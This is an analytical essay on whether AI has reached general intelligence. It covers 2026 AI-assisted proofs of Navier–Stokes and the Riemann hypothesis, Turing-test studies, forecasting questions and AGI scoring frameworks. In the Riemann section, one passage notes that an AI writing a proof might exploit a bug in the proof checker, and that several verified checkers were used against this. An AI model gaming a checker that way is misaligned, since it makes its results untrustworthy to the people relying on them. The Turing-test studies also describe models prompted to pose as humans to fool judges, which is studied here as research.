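The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Freiberger explains in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (2026) that mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations always have physically meaningful solutions. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered no. According to the proof, the equations allow a fluid's motion to break down in a finite time, at what mathematicians call a singularity.

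People played a considerable part in this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 agents running on a model unavailable to the public. OpenAI says it began the effort only on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already been working on closely related equations with the help of language models. Their approach, which applies an outside force to the fluid, came from the earlier researchers Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

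Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had used ideas from his unpublished work, and OpenAI denied it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company later credited him and Alpöge with concurrent work. Anyone can run the Lean proof, but it contains no record of where the ideas came from. Their origin matters here because agents that found the approach themselves would have achieved much more than agents that people had pointed towards it.

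The outside force also leaves some doubt about what OpenAI solved. Scientific American reports that the proof settles the prize problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but that many experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims the stronger result, in which a calm fluid reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had still not released days later, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

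#### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from its unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts the number of significant results at 706. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so the total is not a count of established theorems. It also gives little indication of how much guidance the model needed for each result.

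The most important result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have worked through the proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts it with other recent proofs by AI. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that it uses many ideas people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. A defender of the parrot objection could call this recombination, but then recombination can yield a proof that Keating never expected to see in his lifetime.

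#### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other points have a real part of 1/2. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1.

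The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. He said he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds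 that the work produced more than 250,000 pages.

Alpöge's employer sells Claude and was about to list its shares on the stock market, so independent checking was especially important. It came the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and it already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Hindustan Times appears to have been mistaken when it later reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed this last point.

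An AI writing a proof might also find a bug in the checker, because it searches for anything the checker will accept. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers, including two formally proven never to accept a false argument, and declared "full confidence" in the result. James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99%.

The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't mean that it had found a mistake. Alessandro Maria Masullo also has a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, which mathematicians are still reading.

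#### The third level

These results probably reach the third level if that level requires only a first-rate discovery in which AI did much of the work. They don't show that AI can make such a discovery alone, because OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents and Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. But Alpöge clearly didn't do all the work himself, since he could not explain the finished proof.

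A revolutionary discovery may also need to contain new ideas. Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or an unknown connection between two fields. Keating's first impression was that the proof takes a completely different approach from the quasi-Riemann one. Alpöge calls his code "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. Nobody can say whether Claude found a deep idea or an extremely roundabout argument until other mathematicians understand the proof.

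De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so the Lean code is not a proof. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago also separates proof from understanding, but he defends Alpöge for publishing and says that work on the hypothesis can now begin. De Toffoli and Duede may be right about what mathematics is for, but their definition doesn't change the evidence about ability, because finding a valid argument that mathematicians had sought for 167 years is very hard, whether or not it counts as a proof.

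Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because a model can propose thousands of faulty arguments and Lean will easily reject them all. Medicine and materials science have no comparable checker, so a model has to recognise more of its own mistakes there, which the models in the news experiment did badly. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Claude therefore has to be tested on tasks like this, even though nobody would think to test a human mathematician on them.

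## Have the tests and forecasting questions set in advance been met?

A test set before a system existed is better evidence than examples picked afterwards, because nobody could have chosen it to suit the result. The systems are so uneven that both sides will always have examples. People who think AGI exists can point to the Riemann hypothesis, and people who doubt it can point to whatever Claude still does badly. If a system passes ten tests out of twenty, one writer can truthfully describe only the passes and another only the failures.

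Such a test can still mislead. A machine may pass it by a trick. Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that passed a Turing test in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges excused its ignorance and odd English. A test may also require less than people assumed. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that Deep Blue was skilled at chess but could not have played checkers. Or a test may be too strict, because a condition in the fine print rules out a result that everyone would accept.

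*How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes fixing the rules in advance but letting a judge design any exercise, which neither the machine nor the person it competes with would see beforehand. Developers would find it hard to train a model for such a test, but the result would depend heavily on the judge's skill, which is also the main point of dispute about the Turing test.

### The Turing test

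Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction, often treated as the pass mark, was separate from Turing's criterion, which was a comparison. Judges would first try to tell a woman from a man imitating one, and a machine would then take the man's place. The machine would do well if the judges were wrong as often as they had been with the man.

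*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known pass of the Turing test. It is the peer-reviewed version of results first released in 2025. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the comment in Nature.) Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*. Some were students at the University of California San Diego, and others came from a website that pays people to take part in research.

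| System | Share of games in which judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a human persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to adopt a human persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without the persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 36% |
| Eliza, the 1960s program | 23% |
| GPT-4o, an older model included for comparison | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score about 50%, because the judges could only guess. A score of 73% means judges chose the real person in only 27% of games, so they must have noticed some difference and misread it. Neither model reached 50% without the persona. In a separate replication, some conversations lasted 15 minutes, and the published paper reports that three systems reached at least 50% with suitable instructions.

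Marcus and his co-authors object that systems can pass by using superficial conversational tricks on gullible, non-expert judges. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give Goostman as an example. An earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), partly supports this objection. It used a simpler test in which each judge talked to one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games, and correctly identified real people in 66%. Judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the machine, so the later figure of 73%, which came from ordinary judges, might well be lower with experienced ones.

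Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a more demanding replication in Finnish. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because it would have been trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs greatly from formal written Finnish. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They also let the model write its own instructions, so that its success would depend less on a researcher's skill at writing prompts.

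Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 could not decide. Segersven and Henttonen had registered beforehand that the model would pass if judges did no better than chance, and it passed by that standard. With so few games, though, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. They often took colloquial language as a sign of a human writer, and when they judged by language they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or probed for known weaknesses of language models, although they tried such probes in only 24 exchanges. So Marcus is right that the judges' methods matter, and better methods exist. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model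 got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Other experiments give less clear-cut results. *Who are you?* reports on a public game with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, in which players who were talking to a bot identified it 60% of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on 37 AI systems, with tasks that included conversation, captioning pictures and predicting where a person would look in an image. They found that the gap between AI and people was getting smaller, which is a weaker result than a pass.

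Some models can pass as human with ordinary judges, at least when someone has told them how to behave. There is much less evidence about expert judges who are trying hard to catch them.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

Several older proposals require much more than conversation. In the coffee test, which Scientific American says is often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's home. Making coffee in a familiar kitchen is easy for a robot, but in a stranger's home it has to find the coffee, mugs and water, and work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker.

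The closest evidence on the coffee test comes from the makers of household robots. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* reports that in February 2025 the company Figure said its Helix system could pick up almost anything and use drawers and refrigerators without training for each task. These skills would help a robot make coffee, but companies choose which demonstrations to publish, and a few filmed successes don't establish how often the robot would succeed in a home it had never entered. The test therefore remains open, and a language model without a body cannot attempt it.

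Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree. Language models already do well on many written exams, but these are only part of the test, which also includes laboratory work, group projects and remembering in the third year what the student learned in the first.

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. It gives a score rather than the pass or fail of most older tests, which makes it harder to pass with a single trick. No system is close to a full score, because many jobs are physical, but how much office work AI can do is much more disputed.

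The AGI Society compared Astra with these and other proposals in September 2026. Its list includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design, and an "anytime" intelligence test that uses automatically generated environments of varying difficulty. It also includes Atari games, self-driving cars and robots that do laboratory science. A language model's exam scores don't show how well it would do on most of these tests.

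For both the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the table relies on "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from OpenAI's earlier models. Jones and Bergen found that GPT-4.5 scored 73% or 36% depending on its instructions, so skill at imitation does not simply follow from general ability. This is a reason for caution about expecting a newer model to do at least as well, though that expectation seems reasonable. The AGI Society itself warns against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a different OpenAI model.

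### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage listed the ten tasks that Marcus later cited against Huang. They also made a bet on them. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

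| Level | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it and answer questions without inventing anything |
| Ordinary adult | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive |
| Ordinary adult | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious falsehoods |
| Ordinary adult | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
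| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases |
| Expert | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert |
| Best humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help |
| Best humans | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help |
| Best humans | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help |
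| Best humans | Turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

Under the rules of Marcus and Brundage's bet, ten separate systems would not count, though developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task. The cost has to be modest, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because they did not want the bet to depend on advances in robot hardware.

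No official count exists yet, because the judges are to decide how things stand at the end of 2027. The task most likely to have been met is converting mathematical proofs into formal ones. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that a system would have to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results that the formal libraries already contain or that need little extra reading. Given the many Lean proofs that OpenAI and Alpöge published in 2026, a system would very likely pass such a trial, although those proofs did not come from one.

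The video-game task also looks achievable, given Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, but those environments are much smaller than most commercial games. The tasks that forbid making things up are harder to judge. If Astra's reported 4.2% rate of false statements held for obituaries, an obituary with 25 factual claims would contain about one error on average. A system that can check its sources might do much better. There is no comparable evidence for books and screenplays, and reasonable judges could disagree about what deserves a Pulitzer.

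The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be the mathematical equivalent of a Nobel-calibre discovery, but Alpöge contributed more than the "little or no human involvement" that the discovery task allows. By late 2026, one task looks nearly certain and perhaps five others look plausible, so even counting all six falls short of eight.

A system that did all four of the ordinary tasks and both of the expert tasks would still be two short of the eight it needs. The other two would have to come from the group that Marcus and Brundage describe as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. Even if the system could convert proofs, it would still have to write a great book, write a great screenplay or make a great discovery almost alone. Forrester's complaint about these tasks is therefore partly justified, since a system could fail this test while matching most people at most things. Failing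 is thus weak evidence against AGI, though passing would be strong evidence for it, as Marcus and Brundage agree.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They were much more confident that AI would complete the easier tasks. The same page shows a 99% chance that it would manage the task about novels before 2030 and a 90% chance for the proofs. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

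### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts. One of its best-known questions is when the first "weakly general AI" will exist. The question, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, requires a single system to meet four criteria, all easy for "a typical college-educated human".

The system has to reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges cannot tell from a person in a text conversation. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that the system must convince judges that the human is the AI. Jones and Bergen's result looks like a pass, but Metaculus's administrators noted that judges in earlier Loebner contests had asked deliberately difficult questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the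 four criteria because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the system fail.

The system must also score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge that people also score at least 90% on. The challenge tests common sense through ambiguous sentences. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the system has to work out that "it" means the trophy.

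The third criterion requires a system to score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working only from images of the pages. The mathematics is trivial for a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train large models on much of the internet, where old SAT papers are easy to find, so the best mathematical systems may not qualify.

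Finally, the system must learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* using the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard for machines to learn because a player has to do many things correctly before scoring. The same system must do all four tasks and explain itself, for example by describing its reasoning on an SAT problem.

A developer could still meet most of these criteria by training a model specifically for the tests. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous* gives the hypothetical example of a developer who trains GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be a single network, as the rules require, but it would be no more general than before and possibly worse at other things. A mediocre system built to meet the criteria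 can therefore qualify, while a brilliant one can be excluded because of its training data.

In August 2025 the median forecast for this question was April 2027. By 26 July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, even though the models had improved. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quotes an earlier median of 18 October 2025, which has passed.

The passage of time may explain part of the change. If forecasters think the result has the same chance of arriving each month, the expected wait stays the same until it arrives, so the expected date moves a month later every month. In August 2025 the wait was about 20 months. The same wait eleven months later would have given a median of about March 2028. The actual median was five months later, so time alone doesn't explain the whole change, and better models should have shortened the wait.

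Forecasters might have concluded that AI was progressing more slowly than they had expected, but this is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI model resolving an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture during the period. The median could also have moved because different people were forecasting, and the published median cannot rule this out.

The question's detailed requirements are a more convincing explanation for the later date. Companies have little reason to test a flagship model on a 1984 video game, or to train one without SAT papers. Whenever a powerful new model came out and the question stayed open, forecasters would have had more evidence that ability was no longer the main obstacle. At least one person reasoned this way on a prediction market about the same question, betting against "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and single-system requirements. The later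 date is therefore poor evidence that AI is further from human-level ability. The July median also came before Astra and the autumn's mathematical results.

### Why other forecasts are so much later

Metaculus has a stricter question about the "first general AI system", for which the median forecast in July 2026 was October 2032. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send pictures and sound and are told to ask difficult questions, according to the Longterm Wiki. It must also have general robotic skills. The criteria are set at what at least some humans can do, a much higher standard than what a typical college-educated person finds easy.

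The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), uses a stricter definition still. It requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year of agreement is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

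The condition makes the dates sound earlier than they are. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Metaculus's date of 2028 is earlier mostly because its definition is different. A system could pass an SAT paper and explore 24 rooms long before it outperformed nearly every secretary, tax lawyer and translator. But definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, because Metaculus's stricter question includes robots, which the institute's definition leaves out, and its median is still about 15 years earlier than the superforecasters'. The two groups also seem to disagree about the speed of progress, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating it.

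Even the same people can give very different dates when the wording changes. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to fully take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

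## Do current systems have the full range of human mental abilities?

Most of the tests described so far cover one ability or a few. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) listed the main abilities of the human mind and tested AI systems on each. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

### Ten human abilities

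The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well, and took each group as evidence of an underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and narrow abilities, such as remembering a short string of digits, at the bottom. Since about 2000, the designers of almost all major intelligence tests have followed it, directly or indirectly.

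Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of a total score, with 100% meaning AGI. They divided each ability into smaller tests worth a few points each. For example, a system earns both points for science if it can get the top grade in American exams for advanced school pupils in two of three subjects: physics, chemistry and biology. Developers may have trained a model on published questions, so graders should also try reworded or new ones.

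| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem from a school competition | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
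| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days of other activity | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down speech, or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
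| Speed | React quickly to a picture or sound | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 earned two thirds of its points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Seven of those points came from reasoning, six each from mathematics and hearing, four each from vision and from reading and writing, two from working memory and one from knowledge.

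Neither model scored any points for accurate recall, which accounts for four of the ten retrieval points. To get those four, a system has to give false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions without searching the internet. Both models scored three points for speed because they read, write and do arithmetic quickly. They scored none on the other seven speed tests, several of which require a quick response to images or sounds.

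The definition requires only that a system match an educated adult, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a newer model that was better at mathematics could not score higher there. It could improve on GPT-5's total score of 57% only by gaining some of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost in other areas.

### How much depends on the weights

Long-term memory storage accounts for ten of those 43 points. Speed accounts for seven, working memory, retrieval and vision for six each, hearing for four, reasoning for three and knowledge for one. A system with no long-term storage and perfect marks for everything else would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

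They gave the abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Their scores give quite different totals if one combines them in other ways:

| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Long-term storage left out | 30% | 63% |
| Long-term storage worth 20%, the other nine sharing the rest equally | 24% | 51% |
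| Only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning | 45% | 90% |
| The lowest score for any ability | 0% | 0% |

Changing the weight of long-term memory storage makes a fairly small difference to the result, and whether sight, hearing and speed count at all makes a much larger one. Someone who thinks of intelligence as what a person can show in a written exam would conclude that GPT-5 was close to human level. Judging each model by its weakest ability would show no progress between the two, which anyone who had used both would find hard to believe.

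An average can also be misleading about a single ability. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial problems and the other only on the hardest. They would plot the rate of success, ψ(h), against difficulty, h, and measure how widely the successes spread around their average difficulty, h̄:

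S² = ∫(h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

One proposed definition of generality is 1/S, under which a system counts as more general if it solves the easier problems and then fails abruptly as they get harder. For a system that solves every problem up to difficulty H and none beyond it, S² is H³/12, so its generality falls as it learns to solve harder problems. How a system's success changes with difficulty is worth knowing, but 1/S can't replace a measure of ability.

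### Memory and learning after training

Developers normally stop changing a language model's numerical settings when training ends. During a conversation, the model can use anything in its context window, the material it can take in at once. A new session starts with an empty window, so the model cannot access an earlier conversation unless the software around the model supplies a record of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their storage tests around this gap. The tester presents some information, gives the system the equivalent of two days or a week of other experience, and then asks about it in a new session. The system might have to match a name to a voice, retell the plot of a 3,000-word story, or keep using a comma style that the user asked for the previous week. The tester has to switch off external tools.

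"A Definition of AGI" uses the term "capability contortions" for the usual ways of working around models' lack of long-term memory. Developers give models context windows large enough to hold all the code for a large program, or let them search a database. The paper argues that long contexts take a lot of computing power, can overload a model's attention, and won't be enough for work that builds up over weeks. It suggests that a real long-term memory might be an extra module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

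Excluding tools seems right for internet search, since looking up a fact isn't remembering it. Excluding notes that the system writes and reads itself is harder to justify. About six of the ten storage points are for remembering things that a system could write down, such as a phone number, a procedure or the events of a story. The rest mostly involve faces, voices, films and diagrams. If notes counted and worked perfectly, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to roughly 63%.

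Morris and colleagues leave open whether tests of AGI should allow tools, but suggest deciding by how people do each task in practice. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids. By the same reasoning, a test of office work should allow notes. This seems the better rule for finding out what a system can do.

Even earning all ten points on the storage tests wouldn't show that a system learns from experience. Nearly all the examples involve recalling or applying something the system was told or shown, and none measures whether it gets better at a job with practice. Improving with practice is closer to what Demis Hassabis had in mind in April 2026, when he listed continual learning separately from better memory among the abilities AI still lacked. Greg Brockman set a lower standard, since he would accept a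 system that adapts to its user by writing notes.

### Does a human checklist suit a machine?

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory groups tests by how people perform on them, and the groups might be quite different for machines. An adult who can solve competition algebra can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 could solve the algebra without being able to remember the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They gave reasoning puzzles no extra weight, even though these predict much about a person's other abilities, because the same may not be true of AI. In effect, they use the theory as a checklist, and it is a good one because it includes abilities so ordinary that people seldom think to test for them.

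The same test may also measure different things in a person and a machine. Morris and colleagues say that researchers should check psychological tests for this before using them on computers. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. But Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes conflicting results for earlier models. GPT-4 models did as well as people or better on most theory-of-mind tasks in one set of experiments, but in another set, models did much worse when the researchers reworded the questions. The rewording would have confused few people who understood the original questions.

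The checklist is also stricter than the definition it is meant to represent. Full marks on the pattern puzzles require a score at or above the 90th percentile, which most well-educated adults presumably wouldn't reach. One vision test is to generate a short video, for example of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" at everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough to reach it. An ordinary graduate would therefore score below 100%, so the gap between that graduate and GPT-5 is smaller than 43 points. Giving some graduates the whole set of tests would measure that gap.

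### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems on a grid of performance and generality instead of setting a single pass mark. To reach a level of general AI, a system has to perform at that level on most mental tasks, though it may be better or worse at some. The examples below are from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
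| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

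Level 0 is for tools without AI, such as calculators. The language models of 2023 were at level 2 for short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues put them at level 1 overall because they were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

The grid helps explain some disagreements about AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who said in 2023 that AGI had arrived, were describing level 1. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most paid work, which is closer to level 4. Morris and colleagues think level 2 best fits what most people have meant by AGI.

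Morris and colleagues did not produce a test that would assign a system to a level. They leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and below 100%. Mathematics is clearly no longer a reason to keep the best models at level 1. But Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, and haven't decided whether every level should require it. The best systems of 2026 would have a strong claim to level 2 if it required only written work, but a much weaker one if it also required matching the median skilled adult at learning on the job.

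### Is there one general ability behind the scores?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor, g, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI by treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If that combination accounts for nearly all the variation, a model's result on one benchmark predicts its results on the others well. Among people, the best combination typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

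A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Some of this pattern appears because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the figure was 77%, still higher than the usual range for people. He also cites a larger study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66%. They preferred to call the factor "achievement" because they saw little evidence of the flexible reasoning that psychologists call fluid intelligence.

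The "fall" in Krakauer's title is much less certain. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later models, from the period when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. Random scores for four models would often give a figure close to 64%. When he added models one at a time to a growing sample, the general factor's share on the same benchmarks stayed above 90%.

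He also subtracted the general factor and found that the remaining scores tended to move in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce this result, so it need not reflect a trade-off between abilities. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero, which gives the five benchmarks an average correlation of about −0.25. More informatively, scores in competition mathematics still rose with those in advanced science, and scores in school mathematics rose with those in programming.

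A strong general factor means that a model that beats other models on one benchmark usually beats them on the rest. This can be true even if all the models are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. None of Krakauer's five main benchmarks tests sight, hearing or memory between sessions. GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 for reasoning and mathematics, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so progress on written tests is a poor guide to progress on memory.

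### Can people and machines be ranked on one scale?

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that a system's abilities can't be combined into one neutral score. It describes intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One formula might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another that is about equally plausible might give a very different number. GPT-5's totals of 51%, 57%, 63% and 90% are a small example of this.

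Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. For example, engineers can alter a picture in ways no person would notice and cause an image-recognition system to misidentify it completely. Some critics take this as proof that the system never understood the picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ score isn't evidence enough of broad abilities.

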